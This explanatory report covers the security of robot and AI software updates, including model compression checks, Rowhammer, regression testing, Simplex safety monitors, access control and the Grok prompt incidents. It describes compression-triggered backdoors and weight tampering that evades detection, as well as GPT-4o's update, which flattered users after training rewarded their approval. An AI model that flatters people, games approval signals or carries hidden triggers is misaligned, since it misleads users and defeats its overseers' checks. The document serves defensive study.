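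The result of 0 out of 198 reflects publishers' poor records and does not mean that their files can never be rebuilt. The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the model descriptions, they rebuilt one exactly. When they added two missing details, the rounding behaviour and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the network, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five matched on an Arm processor. The eighth file came from an older version of the compression program and matched in none of the configurations they tried.

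Requiring an exact match is worth the trouble because an attacker can hide changes among any small differences a checker tolerates. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, the researchers estimate that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass their statistical test as rounding. Carefully chosen changes did more damage. By slightly altering the numbers that represent a single word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test did not detect the change. If a rebuild without tampering always gives the same bytes, any of these changes produces a different hash.

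Rebuilding a compressed model from its source weights cannot reveal whether those weights are malicious. An attacker can train a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after compression. Someone who repeats the compression will then get a perfect match that contains the same backdoor.

Calibration data is another weak point. Publishers often run the model on this sample text to measure which weights matter most, and the compression program preserves those weights more accurately. A publisher could choose the data maliciously, and a rebuild that uses the same data would still match. The researchers also could not reproduce the measurements exactly. When they recomputed them from the text that one publisher had named, the results differed slightly, and 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights came out different.

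The signed record the researchers propose would close much of the gap if it covered the calibration data, precision choices and program build as well as the source weights. A single compiler setting that makes rounding consistent removed nearly all the differences between the two types of processor, but as of September 2026 it was not the default in llama.cpp, the program the researchers studied. A simpler option is for the robot maker to compress the signed original, then test and sign the exact file that the robot will load.

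### Memory that changes after the check

A program that secure boot has checked may run in working memory for weeks before the next check. An intruder can alter it there, as TRITON did, and so can hardware faults. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. If a program rapidly accesses the same rows many thousands of times, charge can leak from the cells in a neighbouring row until a 1 becomes a 0, or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The attacking program never writes to the memory it damages, so the usual rules about which program may write where do not stop it.

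In 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated the attack, which they named GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. They reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1% by flipping a single bit in its weights.

Changing one bit can greatly alter a network's weight because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses five of its bits for an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is far larger than anything the network adds to it.

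The attackers' program had to run on the same graphics processor as the model. That can happen on a server that several customers share, but on a robot, an intruder would already need to have a program running there. In the experiment, the attackers ruined the model's accuracy but did not gain control over its answers. A warehouse robot with a ruined model might stop constantly or fail to recognise people.

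Error-correcting memory narrows this gap. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data and uses them to repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. NVIDIA recommended switching it on, and the researchers estimated that this would slow models on the A6000 by up to 10% and take up about 6% of the memory. Error-correcting memory does not protect against an intruder who overwrites the weights through an ordinary program, because it then computes new extra bits to match the new weights.

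The robot can detect an intruder's changes to its weights by hashing them again while it works, preferably on the graphics processor, as Gan and Ghodsi's program does. If it checks every ten minutes and drives at 1.5 m/s, it can travel up to 900 m with altered weights before the next check.

### When the legitimate signer is the problem

All these defences depend on the maker wanting the software to behave as promised. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The software detected official tests from data such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million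 cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

The software behaved like a backdoor that activated when the car was not being tested. It came from the manufacturer, so its signature would have been valid, secure boot would have accepted it, and a second build server would have produced the same file. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to uncover the cheating by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Software that recognises a test is much harder to write when the test looks like normal use. An inspector who had the source code and knew what to look for might also have found the cheating.

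A dispute over Polish trains is harder to judge. In December 2023, members of Dragon Sector, a Polish security group, alleged that the train maker Newag had programmed some of its trains to stop working after visits to independent workshops. SPS, an independent repair company, had hired them because trains it had serviced would not start. The Dragon Sector members said the trains' software contained the coordinates of several workshops and code that could disable a train that stayed at one of them too long.

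Newag denies putting any such code in its trains. It has suggested that someone else may have tampered with the software, and has sued both SPS and the researchers.

The harmful code came from the legitimate supplier if the researchers are right, or from someone who loaded unauthorised software into the trains if Newag is right. Passengers would be stranded in either case, and examining a disabled train may not reveal who put the code there. If a train operator stores a copy of the software and its hash on the day of delivery and after every service visit, an investigator can find out when the code first appeared and who had access to the train at the time.

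## How can an update's behaviour be tested before machines depend on it?

A valid signature shows who approved a warehouse robot's update, but the maker has to test the update to find out what it makes the robot do. No test covers every situation the robot will meet. The maker can compare the new version with the old one on recorded cases, then try it on a few machines before installing it on the rest. The maker can also build the robot so that a simpler program takes over when the new software goes wrong.

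### Better on average, worse on some cases

An update can make a robot's neural network more accurate overall and still make the robot more dangerous. Suppose the maker trains a new network to tell pallets from people and tests it on the same 1,000 images as the old one. The old network gets 900 right and the new one gets 930. The new network may have corrected 70 of the old mistakes but misclassified 40 images that the old one got right, and those 40 may show people crouching beside pallets.

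Software engineers call such a decline after an update a regression. Machine-learning researchers call each lost case a negative flip, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a rate for it:

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

In the example, that is 40 divided by 1,000, or 4%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40 divided by 900, or 4.4%. The two figures differ much more when the old version was often wrong.

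Sheng and Lu measured five updates of small open language models on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the new models gave wrong answers to between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
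| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Programming | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice knowledge | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The four accuracy gains are similar, but the losses differ by a factor of 20. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 got only about 42% of the multiple-choice questions right, and a model that guesses may be right in one version and wrong in the next. The old model also had low confidence in most of the multiple-choice answers that were lost. That pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even high-confidence cases can flip from right to wrong.

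An update can also improve one program and make another worse. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and changed the model while keeping the instructions the same. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6%, but with another set it raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A developer who swaps the model inside a larger program therefore has to test the whole program again.

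*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly but no longer resists an attack on that image. Tests on normal images would miss this regression, so the maker should also repeat the attacks that the old version withstood.

None of these measurements covers a model that controls a robot, so the percentages may not apply to one, but the same method can be used. The maker keeps a fixed library of recorded scenes, runs the old and new versions on it, and lists every scene that only the new version gets wrong. The maker might accept an update that misjudges a few more pallets but refuse one that misses a single person the old version detected.

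A machine could keep the old model after an update and use it for risky cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with three updates, sending the old model the 10% of requests most likely to regress. Only one of the three showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The old model corrected some of the new one's mistakes, but it also made mistakes where the new one would have been right.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

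Comparing versions reveals a problem only if the tests measure it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went with the positive results.

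The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training.

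OpenAI had completed the rollout by Friday 25 April, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A warehouse could make the same mistake by judging an update on pallets moved per hour, because a robot that takes tight corners close to people would score well. The trial should also record how near the robot comes to people and how often it brakes hard. If an experienced technician says that the robot seems wrong, that is a reason to delay the release until somebody has measured what is bothering her. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such judgements, even when the metrics look good.

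### How long a trial has to last

In a staged rollout, the maker sends the update to a small part of the fleet and watches for faults before sending it to the rest. The maker has to decide how long this trial period should last.

A vehicle-day is one vehicle in use for one day. If a fault appears at a steady average rate of λ per vehicle-day, the chance of seeing none in *n* vehicle-days is e^(−λn). This is the standard reliability formula, which also appears in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore:

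P = 1 − e^(−λn)

For a fault that appears once per 1,000 vehicle-days, λ is 0.001. The next table shows how long a trial with 250 vehicles would take.

| Vehicle-days in the trial | Chance that the fault appears | Length of the trial with 250 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | Less than half a day |
| 500 | 39% | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4 days |
| 3,000 | 95% | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 99% | 20 days |

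A trial of 1,000 vehicle-days has a more than one-in-three chance of missing a fault that appears, on average, once every 1,000 vehicle-days.

If the maker updated a fleet of 25,000 vehicles at once, about the number in the Jeep recall, the fault would affect about 25 vehicles a day. The first case would probably turn up within hours, but if engineers needed three days to find the cause and withdraw the update, about 75 vehicles would fail. In a trial with 250 vehicles, the fault would occur about once every four days, so the same three-day delay would lead to less than one further failure on average.

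An update that causes no faults in a trial can still cause many across the full fleet. After 3,000 fault-free vehicle-days, the maker can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about one per 1,000 vehicle-days. A rate just under that would produce nearly 25 faults a day across 25,000 vehicles. To be equally confident that the fleet will average fewer than one fault a day, the maker would need about 75,000 fault-free vehicle-days, or three days' use of every vehicle it has sold.

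The maker can lower this limit by enlarging the test group in steps. If 250 vehicles run the update for 12 days and 2,500 more run it for another 12, all without faults, the limit for the full fleet falls to a little over two faults a day. The rest of the fleet has to wait 24 days for the update, which is a serious drawback if it closes a security hole that attackers are already using.

These figures assume that somebody notices every fault. If owners report only one in ten, the maker needs 30,000 vehicle-days instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of hearing about it. Few owners reported Tesla's braking defect, so a maker should collect fault records from the vehicles automatically.

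The formula also assumes that faults occur independently and at the same steady rate in the trial as in the fleet, but some faults depend on the weather or on running time. A summer trial will not reveal a fault that occurs only in frost. A thousand vehicles running for three days provide 3,000 vehicle-days, but they cannot reveal a fault that appears only after a week of continuous running. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have been much easier to catch because it crashed computers as soon as they loaded it.

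The method cannot detect a backdoor until somebody presents the trigger. Before then, the rate is zero, so the formula gives no chance of detection however long the trial lasts. An attacker can wait until the whole fleet has the update and then use the trigger on many vehicles in one day.

### The Simplex architecture

Because trials can miss rare and deliberate faults, designers also limit what faulty software can do while the machine is working. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that good design, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a machine with learned components will encounter only behaviours its makers anticipated. It recommends adding runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor takes over when a complex program misbehaves. The monitor can do this without identifying the cause, so the same protection can work against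 a bug, a bad update or a backdoor.

The design it builds on, Simplex, began as a way to install updates safely. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi of Carnegie Mellon University described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied it to chip-making equipment so that engineers could introduce a new controller while the process was running. Sha presented the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

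A Simplex system has a complex controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a rule for switching between them. Sha illustrates the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the items, so it cannot add, delete or alter any. A short check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

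A robot's movements are harder to check because nobody can undo them. There may also be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to determine. The monitor allows the command if recovery is possible and rejects it if there is any doubt.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The backup uses control rules from the 747 that had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

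The design works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must also always get to run in time and work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed might occur.

### A monitor for the warehouse robot

In the warehouse robot, the untrusted controller is the navigation program with its neural network. The trusted controller only applies the brakes. The monitor reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from the laser scanner and the robot's speed from wheel sensors.

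Suppose 0.1 seconds pass between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. The robot covers 0.1*v* metres in that time and then needs its usual braking distance, so the monitor must hand over while at least this much space remains:

d = v² / (2a) + 0.1v

At 1.5 m/s, with brakes that slow the robot by 2 m/s every second, the stopping distance is 0.5625 + 0.15, or about 0.71 m. At 3 m/s, it is 2.55 m. The monitor calculates the distance from the robot's actual speed, so it still works if someone has raised the speed limit in the settings file, provided that the scanner can detect obstacles 2.55 m ahead.

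The real distance can be longer because the navigation program still controls the motors during the 0.1 seconds, and a faulty program might accelerate. If the robot can gain 1 m/s every second, it reaches 1.6 m/s before it brakes, and the distance rises to about 0.80 m. Sha's rule therefore covers the state after the command as well as the current one.

The monitor must also allow for people's movement. The robot takes 0.85 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s, including the delay, and a person walking towards it at the same speed covers almost 1.3 m in that time. Ignoring any acceleration, the monitor would have to act when they are about 2 m apart. In a busy aisle, this would stop the robot constantly, and the warehouse's manager might have the monitor switched off. At 0.5 m/s, the distance falls to 0.64 m, so slowing down near people is more practical than stopping for all of them.

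With this monitor, the maker can replace the navigation program without proving that the new one always avoids obstacles. But the monitor prevents only the harm its designers defined. It would not stop the robot from dropping a pallet, taking goods to the wrong bay or parking in front of a fire exit. For an AI agent that gives advice, it is hard even to write a rule that would have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

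### Tests with learned controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built something close to this on a small four-wheeled rover. One computer chip ran two isolated systems. The first had internet access and ran a neural network that steered the rover. The second had no internet access, controlled the motors and ran a monitor based on LiDAR distances.

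The monitor defined three zones around the rover. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 m/s when one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor cut the speed whenever the rover got too close to the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

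These were demonstrations, and the researchers do not report how often the monitor would fail over many runs. They concede that the attack may not count as a proper cyber-attack, since it used a speed multiplier they had built in. They had to find the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. They kept the side zones small, since larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

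A robot arm in a cluttered kitchen needs something gentler than a switch, because stopping whenever an object is near would prevent it from picking anything up. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, instead filter the movements that a vision-language-action model requests. Their program uses depth sensors to build a function *h* that is zero at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space. It then changes the requested movement as little as possible while keeping to a rule, which in its simplest form is:

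rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If *h* were the distance and α were 2 per second, a hand half a metre from a shelf could approach it at up to 1 m/s. The limit would fall to 0.2 m/s at 10 cm and to zero at the surface. The filter applies the rule to points all over the arm and to any object the arm is holding.

In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the arm completed more of its tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues then ran it on a real arm among moving obstacles, with people interfering. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the sensors never make an obstacle seem smaller than it is and the arm accurately follows the corrected commands. At least some of the simulated runs that still ended in a collision presumably violated one of these conditions or another that the guarantee requires.

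A monitor also has to be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. At 1.5 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds 15 cm to the handover distance. A monitor that needed a full second, perhaps because it ran its own large neural network, would have to act at 2.06 m instead of 0.71 m.

### What the monitor has to know

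The monitor depends on its sensors. If malicious firmware removes an obstacle from the LiDAR data, as it did in Hallyburton and Pajic's experiment, the monitor detects a clear aisle and does not brake. *ActFovea* (2026) partly addresses this problem for robot arms by checking whether the camera images are up to date and whether the movement they show fits the arm's own recent movements. This raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points when the images arrived late. However, a corrupted sensor might pass such a check if its false images were up to date and consistent with the arm's movements. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a bumper with a switch wired directly to the brakes, would give the robot some protection that does not depend on the first.

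The monitor must also be programmed with the states from which the simple controller can recover. Nesti and colleagues calculated these states for a motorised arm that balances a pole, using a mathematical model of its movement. When they varied the model's physical values by 5%, they found no state in the calculated set from which recovery failed, but they note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one is the most dangerous error, because the monitor then does not intervene until recovery is impossible.

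A region that was correct at delivery can become wrong as the machine wears. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes have worn until they slow it by only 1 m/s every second. The monitor still hands over control at 0.71 m, but the robot now needs 1.28 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s. The maker could assume weak brakes from the start, which would make the robot stop more often, or have the robot measure its braking every morning.

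Some machines have no simple safe state. The warehouse robot can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a walking robot that cuts its motors falls over. A car that loses drive power on a motorway, as the Jeeps could, is also in danger. For these machines, the trusted controller has to do much more than brake, which makes it harder to check.

The monitor is also software, with its own settings. If someone changes its stored braking rate from 2 to 4 m/s every second, it will not trigger the brakes until only 0.43 m remains, and a robot with working brakes will hit the obstacle at the same 1.1 m/s. Permission to update the navigation program should therefore not include permission to change the monitor.

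## Who should be allowed to change a machine's software?

Access control means deciding which people and programs may do what. On many machines, a single administrator account can do everything. A maker can let people update a robot's navigation program without letting them change its safety monitor only if the two permissions are separate. For software changes, it helps to separate five permissions.

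| Permission | Who might hold it for the warehouse robot | What someone could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Write a change | The maker's programmers | Propose malicious code and hope that others let it through |
| Approve it | A reviewer who did not write it | Wave through somebody else's bad change |
| Sign it | A release manager | Sign a file that nobody reviewed |
| Install it | The warehouse's technicians | Put an approved version on the wrong robot, or at a bad moment |
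| Switch off the checks | Two named engineers | Leave the robot open to unsigned code |

Permission to switch off the signature check needs the tightest control, because once the check is off, anyone who can install software can load code that nobody approved or signed.

The machine or the release system has to enforce the separation. A written rule that programmers must ask before releasing a change will not stop a programmer who can release it alone.

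### Accounts, approvals and switches

If each person has their own account, the owner can check the log to see who made each change and can close one person's access when they leave. Neither works when people share an account. Technicians may leave one login open for the whole shift because typing a password in work gloves is slow, and the factory passwords on the Polish controllers were not tied to any individual.

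Under the rule of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its job requires. If a technician only needs to adjust a robot's speed in crowded aisles, her account shouldn't be able to install firmware, so that a thief with her password can't install it either. In practice, permissions accumulate because people are given extra access for urgent jobs and nobody removes it afterwards. The rule also applies to programs, so an AI agent that writes code for the robot should not be able to approve its own work.

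Two-person approval requires someone other than a change's author to approve it before release. This stops a lone employee, or an intruder with one stolen password, from releasing anything. It also catches honest mistakes, but how many depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. If 20 harmful changes a year reach a reviewer who catches 80% of them, four get through, and a reviewer with fifty changes to approve in a morning will catch fewer. The rule also fails if one person controls two accounts or an administrator can skip the review.

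Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. An attacker can still build a fake login page and pass the victim's code to the real one within seconds, or send approval requests to her phone until she accepts one. Hardware keys that check the site's address help protect against fake pages, but no login method stops an employee from misusing her own account.

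A physical switch requires somebody to stand at the machine to change its software. It can keep malware out, but *TRISIS Takeaways*, the security company Dragos' notes on TRITON, confirms that it cannot stop malware already inside. A switch that cuts the electrical connection for writing to memory is stronger than one whose position the software reads, because malware can ignore the reading. However, a technician must then walk to every robot for every update, which tempts people to leave the switch in the programming position.

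Time-limited service access gives a supplier's technician a login that expires after a set period, such as two hours. Without a limit, a remote connection opened for one repair can stay open for years. The expiry does not remove programs the technician installed, however, and one of these could open another way in. The owner should therefore compare the robot's software with the approved version after each visit.

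A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite the history of changes. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits an entry in the log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the robot must regularly send its latest hash to a computer that the intruder cannot alter. It should also send a copy of the entries, because the hashes cannot restore a deleted log. Even a perfect log cannot prevent a bad change, and it helps only if someone reads it.

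### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that answers questions on his social network, X. Its behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, which is standing instructions that xAI's software adds to the model's input. Editing the prompt changes the answers without changing the model's weights, much as editing the settings file changes the warehouse robot's speed. In 2025, xAI had to explain three bad changes to these instructions within five months.

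In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made a change "they thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read the prompt.

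Babuschkin also wished the employee had talked to him first, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. A former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review. eWeek paraphrases Babuschkin as saying that code reviewers missed the change, which would mean a review existed and failed. On either account, the approval step was at fault because the employee could write the change and get it installed without anyone with authority over the prompt knowingly agreeing to it. Users' scrutiny, like a log, exposed the change after it had affected people.

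In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its policies and circumvented its review process for prompts.

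This time xAI acknowledged that it had a review process and that somebody got around it. That person, at least, could evidently install a change without approval. xAI did not say who it was or how they did it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the person used a stolen account, an administrator's privilege or a gap in the release system. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what happened inside the company.

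xAI promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Only the second measure addresses the permission failure. The other two help people notice a bad change sooner. xAI does have a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub.

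The July failure came from an approved update. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), at about 11 p.m. on 7 July xAI changed code that fed into the X chatbot, which unexpectedly brought back old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

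To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. They blamed three instructions, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. If a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to write more of it. xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

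xAI did not call this code change unauthorised. Whoever approved it had apparently not checked how it affected the finished prompt, and a second approver reading the same code could have missed the effect too. Knight Capital's programmers made a similar mistake when they reused a flag that could start an old function. xAI could have used a hash to compare the complete prompt reaching the model with the approved text, and blocked any prompt that differed.

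xAI's explanation is in some doubt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to an earlier edit, made over the 4 July weekend, when xAI updated its published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI made that edit deliberately, so if it contributed to the trouble, the company had knowingly approved a cause of it. Willison (2026), a collection of a programmer's blog posts, also quotes the objection that a small prompt change does not make other companies' models racist. On that view, the prompt triggered behaviour that xAI's training should have prevented.

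Willison's posts also show that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, because employees updated the GitHub copy by hand. Anyone who relied on that copy was checking different instructions from the ones in use. Publishing the prompt automatically with each release would keep the public copy accurate.

### Who decides after the sale?

xAI runs Grok on its own computers, so nobody disputes its right to control the prompt. A tractor or a robot arm belongs to the customer, while the maker usually keeps the signing key and the repair software.

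Manufacturers and safety engineers argue that restricting who can change a machine's software protects people. An owner who raises a speed limit or disables a sensor may not understand what else depends on it, and the person who gets hurt may be a worker or passer-by who never agreed to the change. Researchers showed that such a change is possible when they altered a transport robot so that it no longer stopped for obstacles.

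Pollution is a documented harm from owners' modifications. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, often with devices that reprogram the engine's computer. The estimate does not cover injuries caused by modified machines. Leaving control with the maker does not guarantee less pollution, since Volkswagen itself put software that cheated on emissions tests in 11 million cars.

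The case for owners' control is best documented for farm equipment. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors. CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* reports that they accused Deere of giving the full version of its repair software only to authorised dealers. Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute* (2026) describes this as the only software that can perform every electronic repair on Deere's machines. A farmer whose tractor stopped during harvest might therefore have to wait for a dealer. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and denied that the way it distributed its tools harmed competition.

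The two sides announced a settlement in July 2026, subject to a judge's approval. For ten years, Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same resources as its dealers. According to Plant Services' *FTC and states secure Right to Repair settlement with Deere & Company*, these include the ability to clear fault codes, reprogram electronic components and restart machines after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also share any new tool with them once more than half of its dealers have it. Deere said it wanted to preserve "equipment safety" but welcomed the agreement.

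An owner with the same tools as a dealer has more power to install software and reset the machine, but those tools need not let her write and sign new code or switch off the signature check. A maker can therefore allow repair while withholding the permissions that much of the safety argument is about. Repair and unsafe use are still hard to separate completely, because clearing a fault code is the last step of a proper repair and also lets someone keep running a tractor with a broken sensor.

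Researchers want access to check whether a machine is as safe as its maker claims. Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues, several of them from the security company Alias Robotics, took apart two robot arms from Universal Robots and a mobile robot from MiR. Taking robots apart helped them report 100 security flaws over two years. They accuse most robot makers of discouraging repairs by supplying spare parts only to certified companies.

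They also found that an older arm, the UR3, ran its safety functions on a chip whose manufacturer did not warrant it for safety-critical equipment. The disclaimer is weak evidence of danger, since chip makers routinely print such warnings and engineers can build a safe system from ordinary chips that check one another. But it raises a fair question for Universal Robots, and nobody outside the company could have asked it without opening the case. Similarly, Dragon Sector could make its allegations about the Polish trains only because its members had read the trains' software.

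Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also gained full control of hardware from different generations of the arm by working around changed connectors. They concede that this ability threatens security as well as the makers' business. An owner could use it to keep a robot working after the maker stops selling parts, but an intruder with the same access could cause harm.

A software lock can also outlast the company that holds the key. If the maker of a 15-year-old robot goes out of business and somebody then finds a security hole, no one can sign an update to fix it. The maker could deposit an unlocking key with a third party, to be released when support ends, but that would give thieves another place to steal it from.

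### Designs that let owners change some things

A maker can let the owner choose a setting within a signed range. Suppose the maker signs a rule that the warehouse robot's speed limit must be between 0.3 and 1.5 m/s. The technicians can then slow the robot without asking anyone, but the robot will reject a limit of 3 m/s.

Limits on individual settings can still allow dangerous combinations. If a heavy load halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², its braking distance from 1.5 m/s doubles from 0.56 m to 1.13 m, even though the load and speed are each within limits. The signed rule therefore has to cover load and speed together.

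Separately signed modules go further by letting the owner choose which parts of the firmware to install, while the device checks each part. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* examined this approach in internet-connected devices from 23 vendors and found five previously unknown flaws. One was in a camera that accepted owners' scripts. The camera checked its main firmware strictly but treated the script as data, so an attacker could hide commands in the script's filename.

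More than half of the update-related flaws publicly reported from 2020 to 2024 involved customisation, according to an automated classification in the same study. This share does not measure attacks, and it may partly reflect how many devices offer customisation and where researchers looked.

Checking each module separately is also not enough, for the same reason that signing each of an AI model's files separately is not enough. An attacker could leave out a module that others depend on or add one that does not belong. The maker could build and sign a complete file for every combination, but 20 optional modules allow about a million combinations (2²⁰).

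The study proposes a design based on chameleon hashes. Unlike an ordinary hash, a chameleon hash lets the holder of a secret key change a file and keep the same fingerprint. In a classic version, the fingerprint hides the sum *m + xr*, where *m* stands for the file, *x* is the secret key and *r* is a number stored with the file. If *m* is 5, *x* is 3 and *r* is 2, the sum is 11. For a new file with *m* = 8, the key holder sets *r* to 1 to keep the sum at 11. Real systems use enormous numbers, so someone without *x* cannot find the right *r*. The update server can therefore swap a module while the device keeps checking the same fingerprint.

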